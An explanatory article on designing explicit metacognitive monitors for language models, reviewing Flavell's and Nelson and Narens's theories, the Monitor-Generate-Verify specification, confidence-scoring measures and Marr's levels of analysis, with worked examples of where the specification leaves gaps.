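# Building metacognition into AI systems as explicit monitors: from specification to neural implementation

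## Metacognition and what a monitor would have to do

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and regulation of its own cognitive processes. People use it when they reread a paragraph they didn't understand or give up on a crossword clue after ten minutes. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1960s, mostly in human memory. Some AI researchers now propose building it into AI systems as a separate component, a monitor, that estimates how well the system's work is going. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Metacognition in LLMs* that papers on language models often use the word more loosely, for any case in which a model reflects on an answer and revises it.

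In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recorded a failure that shows what a monitor would be for. They gave language models Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one puzzle the numbers were 58, 89, 15, 47, 37, 84, 86 and 70, and the target was 168. The model split 168 into pairs (86 + 82, 70 + 98, 89 + 79), could not build the second half of each pair from the remaining numbers, returned to combinations it had already tried, and was still going when it reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that such models read and write. One solution is 58 + 15 + 47 + 37 + 84 + 86 − 89 − 70 = 168. Partway through, the model's output included the remark that the solution was "not coming easily". The remark led to a change of method, working backwards from the target, but never to a decision to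 stop. When the prompt did not invite them to decline a puzzle, four of the five models in the main comparison never did, and the fifth did so less than 1% of the time.

A monitor would add a running estimate of whether the search is getting anywhere. Something else would then have to act on that estimate by switching method, asking for help or quitting. Either part can be missing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sabotaged the working environments of coding agents, which are language models that a surrounding program calls in a loop so that they can run commands and edit files. Only an outsider could repair the damage, which included making the source folder read-only. The researchers marked the step at which the agent's own tool output was enough to show this. Agents reached that step in 98.6% of runs, usually early, yet 33.5% of runs used the whole budget of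 80 steps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes something similar with ill-posed questions, where models identify the missing premise early and then fall into loops of self-doubt. In both cases the evidence was in the text, but the transcripts alone don't show whether anything inside the network amounted to an estimate of being stuck.

### Flavell, and Nelson and Narens

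The vocabulary for such a component comes from two theories of human metacognition. The first, published in 1979 by John Flavell, the American developmental psychologist who named metacognition, has four interacting parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what people have learned about how they and others think ("I forget names"), about tasks (a contract takes longer to read than a novel of the same length) and about strategies (self-testing works better than rereading). Metacognitive experiences are feelings that arise during a task, such as the sense that a page is too hard. Goals define what counts as success. Strategies are what the person does, and Flavell distinguished cognitive strategies, which make progress, from metacognitive ones, which check it. For example, adding up a column of figures is a cognitive strategy, while adding it again to check the total is a metacognitive one.

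Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, treat these parts as a loop. A student who feels lost in a proof draws on what she knows about proofs, picks a strategy such as working through a small case, and checks how it went. The check produces new feelings about her performance rather than the difficulty of the task. The episode may also add to, delete from or revise her stored knowledge.

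Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, considered only memory and defined the structure more precisely. They split cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring sends information up to the meta level, which exercises control by sending down decisions to start, continue or end an action. They compare monitoring and control to the two ends of a telephone handset. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, just as speaking into a handset tells the speaker nothing about the other party, so monitoring has to be a separate channel. The object level has no model of the meta level. They also describe monitoring without control, which they compare to a time traveller who can watch history but not change it. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, place current language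 models close to this case because the models can have signals related to their own reliability and still fail to use them in choosing actions.

### Four judgements

Nelson and Narens use the example of a college student preparing for an exam, and the judgements that psychologists ask people to make can be matched to different points in that student's week.

An *ease-of-learning* judgement is a person's prediction, before any study, of how hard an item will be to learn. For example, someone given a list of German vocabulary might guess that *Schmetterling* will take longer to learn than *Haus*.

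A *judgement of learning* comes during or after study. The person can recall an item now and predicts whether they will still recall it on a later test. For example, the student closes the book on Thursday night expecting to remember the word on Friday.

A *feeling of knowing* is a person's judgement of whether they know something they cannot currently recall. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, give the example of someone who can be strongly convinced that they know Elton John's real name but be unable to recall it. A fast version of the judgement seems to come before the memory search, as when a quiz contestant hits the buzzer before having the answer.

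*Retrospective confidence* comes last and is a judgment of how likely the answer just given is to be right. A passer-by who directs a tourist to the station and then wonders whether it was the second left has low retrospective confidence.

The first three do not correlate highly with one another, which led Nelson and Narens to suspect that they track somewhat different aspects of memory. A single confidence number may therefore not serve every purpose in a monitor.

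Human monitoring can also be very inaccurate. In one experiment, students were told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it, and then recalled only 49%. One source of error is that a judgement made straight after study may draw on short-term memory, which predicts recall a minute later but not a week later. In Nelson and Narens's first experiments, which used pairs of numbers and words, people's feelings of knowing were nearly identical on retest but barely predicted what they would later recognise, so consistent judgements are not necessarily accurate. The eventual explanation was that the pairs had never registered in long-term memory well enough for there to be much to monitor.

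Nelson and Narens responded by treating introspective reports as readings from an imperfect instrument that should be checked against performance. They insisted that even a faulty reading matters if the system acts on it. People do act on these readings, searching longer before giving up when their feeling of knowing is stronger.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. If there were only three candidates, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to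 the text, and runs the model again.

The network has many layers, often several dozen, between the input and the logits. At each layer, it holds a vector called the hidden state for each token, typically containing thousands of numbers. Each layer updates this vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the network computes the logits from the final hidden state.

Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate steps before the answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so the chain works like scratch paper. It ends when the model produces an end-of-reasoning token or reaches an outside limit. The probability of that token, relative to all the others at each step, therefore already determines when an ordinary model stops, but it need not reflect any estimate of progress. A designer who wants such an estimate can look for it in the written text, the logits or the hidden states.

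### Monitoring, and behaving as if

A model that gives up on hard Countdown puzzles and attempts easy ones behaves as if it monitored itself. But it might have learned only about the puzzles, namely that attempts tend to fail with eight numbers and succeed with four.

Fleming and colleagues drew this distinction for people and animals, separating second-order behaviour, meaning a decision about another decision, from a meta-level representation of the first decision. When a person in a vision experiment reports a flash of light and adds that she is fairly sure, her certainty might rest on a representation of her own decision process, or simply on how bright the flash was. In one family of models, the same sensory evidence drives both the choice and the confidence, and nothing monitors the decision process. It is similarly unclear whether animals that learn to skip difficult trials are monitoring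 their own decisions.

Here, an explicit monitor is an identifiable part of a system whose output estimates the state or success of the system's own processing. The best evidence for something like this in humans is that some brain damage makes people's confidence less accurate without impairing their performance on the task. An engineer can look for the same dissociation by disabling the suspected monitor and checking what is impaired. Fleming and colleagues caution that a separable representation that controls confidence need not represent the process that performs the task, and this applies to AI systems too.

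For some purposes, the difference between an explicit monitor and a good imitation doesn't matter so long as the behaviour is good. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, defines metacognition partly as a system's ability to monitor and control its own processes. By design, it assesses what a system accomplishes and not how, so the two would score the same. But they behave differently when surface cues mislead, as when a four-number puzzle looks easy but is very hard. An explicit monitor also has an output that a designer can inspect, test and connect to something else.

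### Inside the network or around it

A monitor can sit outside the model, in the program that calls it. Chen and colleagues built a set of rules that detects the pattern of errors showing that an agent is blocked, then prompts the agent to review what work remains. With these rules, one model that rarely used the option of asking a human for help raised its success rate after the environment was repaired from 7.6% to 21.8%. Such rules are easy to read and check, but somebody has to know the pattern beforehand. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) makes a similar point about stopping rules in surrounding programs generally. Developers must write them for each task, and many popular frameworks instead rely partly on signals generated by the model to decide whether to continue.

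Upreti and colleagues think agent designs usually lack a layer that monitors the whole run. They argue that loops that make a model retry or reflect come closest, but that these usually revise a local answer without regulating the whole run.

A monitor inside the network, or attached to its hidden states, has access to information that may never reach the text, but nobody can tell what such a monitor measures by reading it. An outside monitor counts as *self*-monitoring only if the system is defined to include both the model and the monitoring program.

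### Scoring a monitor

Researchers judge a monitor's estimates by two properties, and a monitor can have either without the other.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, there are six right–wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nelson and Narens used a related measure, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total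 of the two. In this example, gamma is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Calibration is how well confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Expected calibration error is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If ten answers have confidence 0.9 and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If ten more have confidence 0.6 and five are right, the gap is 0.1. The bins are the same size, so the expected calibration error is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.15.

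A monitor that outputs 0.6 for every answer, on a test where 60% of answers are right, has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so it is useless for deciding which answers to distrust. A monitor that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is far too confident. Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a designer can use some graded answers to rescale the scores, but rescaling that preserves the order of the answers can't correct a bad ranking.

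Good calibration and a high AUROC don't establish that a monitor is monitoring the model. Suppose a model solves nine of ten four-number puzzles and three of ten eight-number ones, and a rule outputs 0.9 for the short puzzles and 0.3 for the long ones. The rule takes no input from the model, yet its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.81. On puzzles of only one length, its AUROC drops to 0.5, and any proposed monitor should at least be scored this way.

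The functions can clearly be written down, since Oh and Gobet turn both psychological theories into algorithms, though they state that they offer no empirical validation. For findings about real models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking what the system monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result controls what the system does next. It is still an open question whether a neural network can be made to compute such functions, and what evidence would show that it was computing them rather than something merely correlated with them.

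## A detailed specification: Monitor-Generate-Verify

Many systems built on language models work in two stages. The model writes a solution, and then the same model or another one criticises or scores it so that the model can revise. Oh and Gobet call this design Generate-Verify. They object that nothing in it assesses the task or chooses an approach before the writing starts. A reasoning model may begin by remarking on how hard a problem looks, but the design does not require the remark or use it to choose a method. Oh and Gobet propose adding a monitoring stage at the start, and call the result Monitor-Generate-Verify, or MGV. They build it by translating the theories of Flavell and of Nelson and Narens into algorithms. As evidence that the extra stage is needed, they cite another group's finding that models lose nearly 20% in accuracy when they start badly.

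### What a bad start costs

In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on QwQ-32B and several DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, open-weight reasoning models from early 2025. They ran each model 32 times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. For each model they picked ten wrong responses, each to a different problem that the model sometimes solved. They kept the first 15% of each response and had the same model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started the same problems afresh, an effect they named the prefix dominance trap.

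Oh and Gobet say that models in this trap commit early to a poor approach and seldom recover, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. Accuracy fell, but the 14-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer 28.75% of the time when Luo and colleagues made it continue from the first 30% of a failed response. The experiment also doesn't show that these beginnings contained a poor approach, since we know only that they came from responses that ended in wrong answers.

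In one printed example, the model recovered from a bad beginning but failed because of a different mistake. The problem asks for the greatest number that lies below BD² for every rhombus ABCD with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its centre at the origin. This is a lower limit, but the beginning was an attempt to find an upper one. In the continuation, the model looked for the lower limit but ignored the condition that the other diagonal must also reach the curve, so it answered 80 instead of 480.

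Later experiments confirm that a wrong beginning lowers accuracy, and that a longer one lowers it more. *ParaThinker* (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of its own failed attempts at AIME problems, and accuracy fell as the prefix grew. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports a similar decline on 131 questions from another mathematics benchmark, with prefixes of 10% to 90% of a wrong response.

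It is less clear how soon the damage becomes hard to undo. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cut failed attempts by the model Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces shown, continuations from the early cuts often succeeded, and the success rate dropped sharply only at later cuts. This fits poorly with the idea that the trap takes hold within the first 15%.

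Models also cope well with some kinds of error. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct chains of reasoning from nine models and altered them, for instance by inserting a false mathematical fact. The models nearly always recovered, though less reliably when the change came early. But all nine models had already solved these problems, whereas Luo and colleagues chose problems that each model sometimes failed. Planted errors also differ from a model's own, which it may well be prone to repeat.

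Most wrong answers need not come from early commitment, either. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model answered multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of its reasoning and stayed ahead. In the rest, the model settled on the wrong option later. Settling early can also be harmless. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that on easy problems the network determines its answer well before the visible reasoning ends.

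Bad beginnings are therefore a problem, at least for small and medium-sized open models, but none of these experiments tests whether assessing the problem first would have prevented them. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) comes closest. It samples several first steps and keeps the good ones, which cuts computation by up to 70%, but it judges the steps only after the model has written them.

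The remedies that have worked don't involve a prior assessment either. Luo and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel and had them exchange short summaries as they ran, which cut the 14-billion-parameter model's gap from 19.88 points to 7.81. Jeon and colleagues trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed attempt, then inserted the instruction "Resolve this concisely" as a new message from the user. Average accuracy across four models and six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained a model on solution beginnings that contained a deliberate error. The model then solved 24% of problems that started with flawed reasoning, against 19% for the comparison model.

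### The Flavell loop

The first MGV algorithm turns Flavell's theory into a loop whose cycles are numbered τ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Countdown puzzle with target 168 can serve as an example.

The loop starts with a task and a goal. Flavell treated these as the same thing, but Oh and Gobet separate them so that one task can have different goals, such as a quick approximation or a checked solution. Here the task is the puzzle and the goal is an expression that equals exactly 168.

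Monitoring has two steps. The system first retrieves whatever it knows that bears on the task and goal. This might include a fact about itself ("I lose track of which numbers I have used"), about the task ("eight numbers allow a huge number of combinations") or about strategies ("working backwards sometimes helps"). From cycle 1 onwards, the experiences of the previous cycle bring in further knowledge, which the system adds to what it has already retrieved. The system then produces an experience of difficulty:

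difficulty = *feel*(task, previous outcomes) ⊕ *assess*(task, knowledge)

The function *feel* stands for a raw sensation, such as being confused. *Assess* stands for a judgement based on knowledge, such as remembering that puzzles of this size usually take a long time. The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is one or the other but not both.

In the generation stage, the system selects a strategy based on the difficulty, the knowledge, the task and the goal, and then carries it out. Flavell didn't say how the selection works, but Oh and Gobet infer from his examples that it has two phases. The system first uses stored knowledge to diagnose a vague difficulty, then uses the diagnosis to retrieve a strategy. Someone confused about a procedure might realize that some steps are missing and look for a worked example. In the puzzle, the system might split 168 into 86 + 82 and try to build each part.

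Verification begins with an experience of how the attempt went, and this determines which check the system runs:

- If its understanding seems fragmented, it checks whether the results hang together.
- If the results seem doubtful, it checks whether they are plausible given what it already knew.
- If they are unexpected, it compares them with its initial expectations.
- If progress is uncertain, it asks whether the results lead towards the goal.

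The failed attempt to build 82 would call for the last of these checks. The system then stores the episode's experiences, strategies and outcomes, updates its knowledge and tests whether it has reached the goal. If it hasn't, the next cycle begins, and the failure influences the sense of difficulty.

This loop ends only when the system reaches the goal. The stopping test depends on the strategy's result and not on the check the system has just run, so a finding that the approach won't work can influence the next cycle but can't end the search. A faithful implementation would therefore run forever on a puzzle without a solution, the failure Guan and colleagues observed in models without a monitor.

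Oh and Gobet acknowledge the problem and trace it to Flavell's theory, which has no working memory to carry information from one cycle to the next. They write that a system with such a memory could give up after repeated failures, after too much total effort, when another goal has become more important, or when the pattern of results shows that the goal cannot be reached. They leave these criteria out of the algorithm.

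### Studying and recalling

Nelson and Narens's theory becomes two algorithms, one for studying material and one for recalling it.

The study algorithm first sets a *norm of study*, the level of mastery to reach before stopping, by multiplying the target score by one plus the expected forgetting. A student who wants 90% on Friday's test and expects 20% decay needs 0.9 × 1.2 = 108% mastery. The algorithm then divides study time among the items in inverse proportion to how easy they seem. If it has 60 minutes for two words with ease ratings of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the easy word gets 12 minutes and the hard one gets 48. After each round, the algorithm makes a judgement of learning for every item and drops those that have reached the norm, stopping when none remain.

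The recall algorithm starts with a question and two thresholds. The confidence threshold is initially the median confidence of the system's past correct answers. If those confidence values were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the threshold would start at 0.8. The threshold for feeling of knowing is initially the median strength of that feeling in past successful retrievals.

In each cycle, the system estimates its feeling of knowing with two counters. FOK⁺ adds up evidence that the item is in memory, and FOK⁻ adds up evidence that it is absent. A person asked for the capital of Burkina Faso may remember learning it for a school quiz and think it starts with O, both of which add to FOK⁺. The same person may be sure of never having heard the name of the city's mayor, which adds to FOK⁻ and allows a quick "don't know" answer. All the evidence consists of what the person can recall about the item.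 Nelson and Narens's "No-Magic Hypothesis" rules out direct access to memories below awareness.

The sum of the two counters measures how much evidence there is, and the system compares it with the feeling-of-knowing threshold. There are three possible states:

- If the sum is below the threshold, the system searches *intensively*, attending harder to cues in order to gather more evidence.
- If the sum is at or above the threshold and FOK⁺ is larger, it carries out a *standard* search.
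- If the sum is at or above the threshold and FOK⁻ is larger, it *terminates*.

The system controls only its attention to cues. The search that follows is automatic and may return the same answer several times in a row. If the search finds an answer that meets the confidence threshold, the system gives that answer. If the search finds nothing and FOK⁻ is larger than FOK⁺, the system gives up. In every other case, it lowers both thresholds and starts another cycle. Lowering the thresholds is based on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting something good enough because looking further takes time and effort.

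### One retrieval by hand

Suppose FOK⁺ is 0.6 and FOK⁻ is 0.2 throughout, and the feeling-of-knowing threshold starts at 0.5. Their sum is 0.8 and FOK⁺ is larger, so every cycle is a standard search. Each search returns the same answer with confidence 0.40, while the confidence threshold starts at 0.80.

After each failure, the system computes a factor β = exp(−α × burden), where α is the decay rate (0.1 in this example) and the burden is the cycle number plus the number of failed attempts so far. Cycles are numbered from 0, so the burden is 0 + 1 = 1 after one failure, 1 + 2 = 3 after two and 2 + 3 = 5 after three.

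Oh and Gobet use β differently in their main text and appendix. The main text multiplies the starting threshold by β to get the new one, while the appendix multiplies the current threshold by β, so the reductions compound.

| Failed cycles | Burden | β | Threshold (main text) | Threshold (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.741 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.607 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
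| 4 | 7 | 0.497 | 0.397 | (already accepted) |

After three failures, the threshold is below 0.40 under the appendix's formula but not under the main text's. A program that follows the appendix answers on the fourth cycle, while one that follows the main text searches once more and answers on the fifth. The version of 30 November 2025 still contains both formulas.

A difference of one cycle is small, but the two rules soon diverge. After *n* failures, the main text's threshold is 0.80 × exp(−0.1 × (2*n* − 1)) and the appendix's is 0.80 × exp(−0.1 × *n*²). By the tenth failure, the main text's threshold is 0.12 and the appendix's is about 0.00004, which is low enough for the system to accept almost anything.

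Under either formula, the system eventually gives an answer it has already rejected several times, without having learned anything new about it. This is satisficing, and it may be reasonable when a guess is better than no answer. But Oh and Gobet also suggest the confidence threshold as a remedy for hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. They reason that the system would keep searching instead of giving an uncertain answer, but in this run it keeps searching and then gives the uncertain answer anyway. If the confidence of 0.40 is well calibrated, such answers are wrong 60% of the time. To prevent this, a designer would need to set a minimum for the threshold and add a rule for declining to answer when the threshold reaches it.

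If someone convinced that they know Elton John's real name retrieved nothing on each attempt, the algorithm could keep searching forever. Lowering the confidence threshold makes no difference when there is no answer to accept, and the search continues as long as FOK⁺ stays larger than FOK⁻. The counters take the previous result as an input, so repeated failure could in principle shift the balance towards FOK⁻, but the equations don't specify by how much.

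### What a programmer would still have to settle

These points come from reading the printed equations literally, as anyone trying to turn them into code would have to.

The largest gap is that *feel* and *assess* have names and inputs but no rule for computing an output. Every value for difficulty, feeling of knowing and judgement of learning in MGV comes from one or both of these functions, and confidence comes from *assess* alone. The worked run therefore needed made-up values for the counters and the confidence. A programmer could have *feel* return a random number and still satisfy the equations.

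The exclusive-or (⊕) that joins *feel* and *assess* is defined for true and false, but Oh and Gobet don't say what type of quantity the two produce. If one returned 0.7 and the other 0.4, the equation wouldn't determine the result. They say they chose the operator because raw feelings and knowledge-based judgements typically alternate instead of blending. On that account, ⊕ selects one of the two, and a programmer needs to know what determines the choice. Averaging the numbers would implement the blending that the operator is meant to exclude.

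Feeling of knowing also changes type between algorithms. In the study algorithm, it is a single number whose inverse sets the study time. In the recall algorithm, it is a pair, FOK⁺ and FOK⁻, which has no inverse. Subtracting FOK⁻ from FOK⁺ would give a single number, but it could be zero, which has no inverse, or negative, which would make the study time negative.

If a judgement of learning is a probability, the student can never reach the 108% target, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The gap to the norm never falls below 0.08, so no item leaves the list and the student never stops studying. Mastery might go beyond 100% in the sense that a pianist can keep practising a piece she already plays without mistakes, but then the algorithm needs a scale for it, and Oh and Gobet don't supply one. Reaching the target also wouldn't guarantee the 90% the student wanted, since losing a fifth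 of 108% leaves 86.4%.

The term "judgement of learning" also causes trouble because it has two meanings. Psychologists use it for a prediction of *later* recall, which already allows for forgetting, so comparing it with a norm that has been raised to allow for forgetting would count the forgetting twice. Oh and Gobet avoid this by using the term for current mastery. A programmer who borrowed a measure from the psychological literature would therefore be putting the wrong quantity into their formula.

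The recall algorithm also has smaller problems. Its intensive state is meant to stop the system from quitting on weak evidence, but the protection lasts for only one search. If that search finds nothing and FOK⁻ is even slightly larger than FOK⁺, the system quits at the end of the same cycle. When the evidence is plentiful, tiny differences between the two counters decide the outcome. With a threshold of 0.5, counters of 0.41 and 0.40 lead to a standard search if FOK⁺ is larger, but the system gives up without searching if FOK⁻ is larger. If the counters are exactly equal, the main text's algorithm stops, and the appendix's equations don't cover the case.

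The system's record of its own history is also incomplete. As printed, the program leaves the loop when it gives an answer, before it reaches the line that stores the cycle. It therefore stores only unsuccessful cycles in long-term memory, although the starting thresholds depend on past successes. Moving one line would fix that. A harder problem is that the algorithm has no step for determining which past answers were correct.

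### What Oh and Gobet claim

Few of these gaps contradict what Oh and Gobet claim for MGV. They report no experiments, though a later test ran the Flavell loop by prompting a model on grade-school mathematics problems. They also state that they offer "no normative justification" for the design, meaning no argument that it is the best way to use limited resources. They take the psychological concepts as given and try to preserve their detail. They contrast this approach with work that derives metacognitive behaviour from costs and benefits, including an account by Callaway and colleagues of when to stop searching memory. Oh and Gobet describe the result as a vocabulary for diagnosing what reasoning systems lack.

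Oh and Gobet also identify several choices as their own. They separate task from goal, infer the two-phase selection of strategies, and use an exclusive-or that they call a simplification of what may be richer interactions. Nelson and Narens didn't say when experience passes into long-term memory, and Oh and Gobet tentatively place this step in the verification stage. They largely accept both theories without examining the controversies around them, and they acknowledge that other theories of metacognition might lead to a different specification.

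They acknowledge that they have not proposed how to implement felt difficulty or the two FOK counters. The feelings might be learned representations, hand-designed features, or something that emerges from the architecture. They also point out that their algorithms, which run one step after another, do not match transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which do much of their processing in parallel. They have not worked out how much computation the additional cycles would need, or whether a simpler monitor would work as well.

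Their discussion does point to existing work that might help. They suggest monitoring the model's internal representations as well as its statements, citing findings that implicit measures of a model's confidence are more sensitive than the confidence it states in words. They also see a parallel between the FOK counters and MeCo, a method that detects weak and strong signals in a model's hidden states to decide when it should use a tool. The equations would also let a designer compute confidence from the logits, use entropy (a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are) as a proxy for felt difficulty, or build accumulators that keep running totals of evidence, as FOK⁺ and FOK⁻ do.

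## What a specification without an implementation establishes

Oh and Gobet describe MGV as a statement of what a system should compute, not how a neural network would compute it. Vision researchers drew much the same distinction in the 1970s. David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example.

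### Marr's three levels

Marr's top level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or if they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. Together these conditions define addition, so they determine what the register should compute without any examination of how it works.

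The middle level is a choice of representation and algorithm. A cash register that represents prices in decimal digits can add the rightmost digits first and carry, a procedure that wouldn't work with Roman numerals. The bottom level is the physical device. A child using a pencil may carry digits in the same way as a register built from transistors. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to build a machine that played noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

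MGV has the loops, variables and thresholds of a middle-level description, and anyone who supplies the numbers can trace it by hand. But its most important steps, *feel*, *assess* and *select*, are only names, and it fixes no representation for felt difficulty. A programmer can write "total = add(total, price)" and leave *add* for someone else to define because arithmetic determines what it must return, but no theory determines what *feel* must return.

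A designer could define some of the judgements. Confidence could be the probability that an answer is right, given the information available to the monitor. Feeling of knowing could be the probability of picking the right answer from a list after failing to recall it. Each definition refers to an event that either happens or doesn't, so anyone can check the estimates. Felt difficulty is harder to define because it could mean the chance of failing or the time needed. Sorting five hundred names into alphabetical order takes hours but almost anyone can do it, whereas a trick question takes seconds but most people get it wrong. Which of them a monitor should rate as harder depends on what the rating is for, a question about *why* that MGV doesn't address.

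An earlier working paper by Marr, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), has four levels because it separates describing an algorithm from committing it to particular mechanisms. The extra level suits language models because the choice of chip makes little difference to what a network computes, but a designer still has to choose which part of the network, or of the program around it, implements *feel*. Logits, entropy, accumulators and hidden states are alternative candidates.

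### Reasons to write the specification first

Marr argued for specifying what a system should compute before working out how, partly because earlier models had failed without this step. *Vision* (1982) describes early network models of stereo vision, the perception of depth from differences between the two eyes' images. The designers never stated precisely what problem the networks should solve, and almost all of the networks computed the wrong thing. Someone who attaches an entropy reading to a language model and calls it a monitor, without specifying what it should detect, also risks computing the wrong thing.

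Even a partial specification helps people notice when they use the same word for different things. Among the groups Liu and colleagues survey, one defines metacognition as the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations. Another uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A third defines "meta-reflection" as maintaining performance by changing strategy when the task changes. In MGV's terms, the first two groups study the output of *feel* or *assess*, and the third studies *select*. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so opposite findings from these groups need not conflict.

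Writing a theory as equations also reveals assumptions that nobody had noticed. Guest and Martin (2021), in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*, argue that modelling forces psychologists to analyse, specify and formalise intuitions that would otherwise go unexamined. In MGV, for example, "allow for forgetting" sounds like sensible advice to a student, and the impossible target of 108% appears only when the advice is written as a multiplication. Writing code exposes still more assumptions. Weiskopf (2020), in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, points out that turning a loosely stated model into a program forces many specific decisions, such as the values of its parameters. A programmer implementing MGV would have noticed at once that its two threshold formulas conflict, because they would have had to pick one.

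A specification also helps an engineer separate the possible causes of a visible failure. Suppose a system built on the recall algorithm keeps searching for an answer it doesn't have. FOK⁻ may be too low, which is a fault in monitoring. FOK⁻ may be high but the search continues anyway, which is a fault in control. Or the search may keep returning wrong answers that the system correctly rejects, which is a fault in the memory search. The engineer could distinguish these faults from a log of the counters and the confidence, even though the transcripts could look identical.

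Some predictions follow without any account of *feel*. The confidence threshold falls with every failed cycle, so the recall algorithm can give a low-confidence answer only after a long search. If confidence is at all accurate, late answers should be wrong more often than early ones. A rival design with a fixed threshold would never give those low-confidence answers, so its late answers should be right more often. Theories much vaguer than MGV can yield predictions too. Weiskopf cites a 1970s theory which assumes that people process a stimulus from its surface features towards its meaning, and that the further they get, the better they remember it. Those two assumptions are enough to predict that people who attend only to how a word looks will recall it worse than people who attend to its meaning.

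Comparing two implementations also requires a specification that both implement. In *Vision*, Marr prints a formula for the first filtering of an image beside a cross-section of a retina and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip, and argues that at the most general level all three describe the same function. But Cooper and Guest (2014), in *Implementations are not specifications*, warn modellers not to confuse a program with the theory behind it, because models generally include assumptions that belong only to the implementation. For instance, a researcher may simulate object recognition in LISP without supposing that the brain uses LISP's list-handling commands.

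Cooper and Guest recommend replication as one way to deal with this. If a second team builds a feeling-of-knowing monitor from the specification alone and gets different results, the first team's results probably depended on something the specification left out.

### What remains open

A clear specification may still be hard for a network to carry out. In Marr's *Vision*, an imaginary critic objects that one theory of a process might be vastly better than another, but neural networks might manage only the worse one. Marr agreed, and thought this had already happened with the perception of shape from shading. B. K. P. Horn had worked out equations that recover a surface's shape from its shading, and a computer can solve them in simple cases. People are poor at this task, and Marr suspected that they use a cruder method. He still thought Horn's work was worthwhile as background for identifying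 that method. Training might likewise give a language model a crude substitute for feeling of knowing, such as an estimate of how common the words in a question are.

Nobody can estimate how much compute MGV needs without choosing a mechanism. One cycle of the Flavell loop has ten named operations, counting the test for success. If each were a separate call to a language model, one call would work on the task and up to nine would supervise it. Reading from hidden states, which the network computes anyway, would take far less compute. A sensible design also doesn't guarantee better answers, because a monitoring stage might misjudge a problem and steer the model away from a method that would have worked.

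There is also more than one way to divide the work among components. Weiskopf describes how psychologists kept redrawing their models of memory. A model from 1968 had sensory, short-term and long-term stores. By 1974 there was a "working memory" with a central executive and separate components for sounds and for images, and later versions added another buffer. MGV's two counters could be redrawn too. A single counter holding FOK⁺ minus FOK⁻ would be simpler, but it would read zero both for someone with no evidence and for someone with equally strong evidence on each side. Experiments would have to show whether a system gains anything from telling those two cases apart. Oh and Gobet accept that MGV alone can't show whether two counters come close to the best way of deciding when to stop, whether thresholds should fall exponentially or in a straight line, or whether a system needs three separate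 kinds of metacognitive knowledge.

### Wishful names

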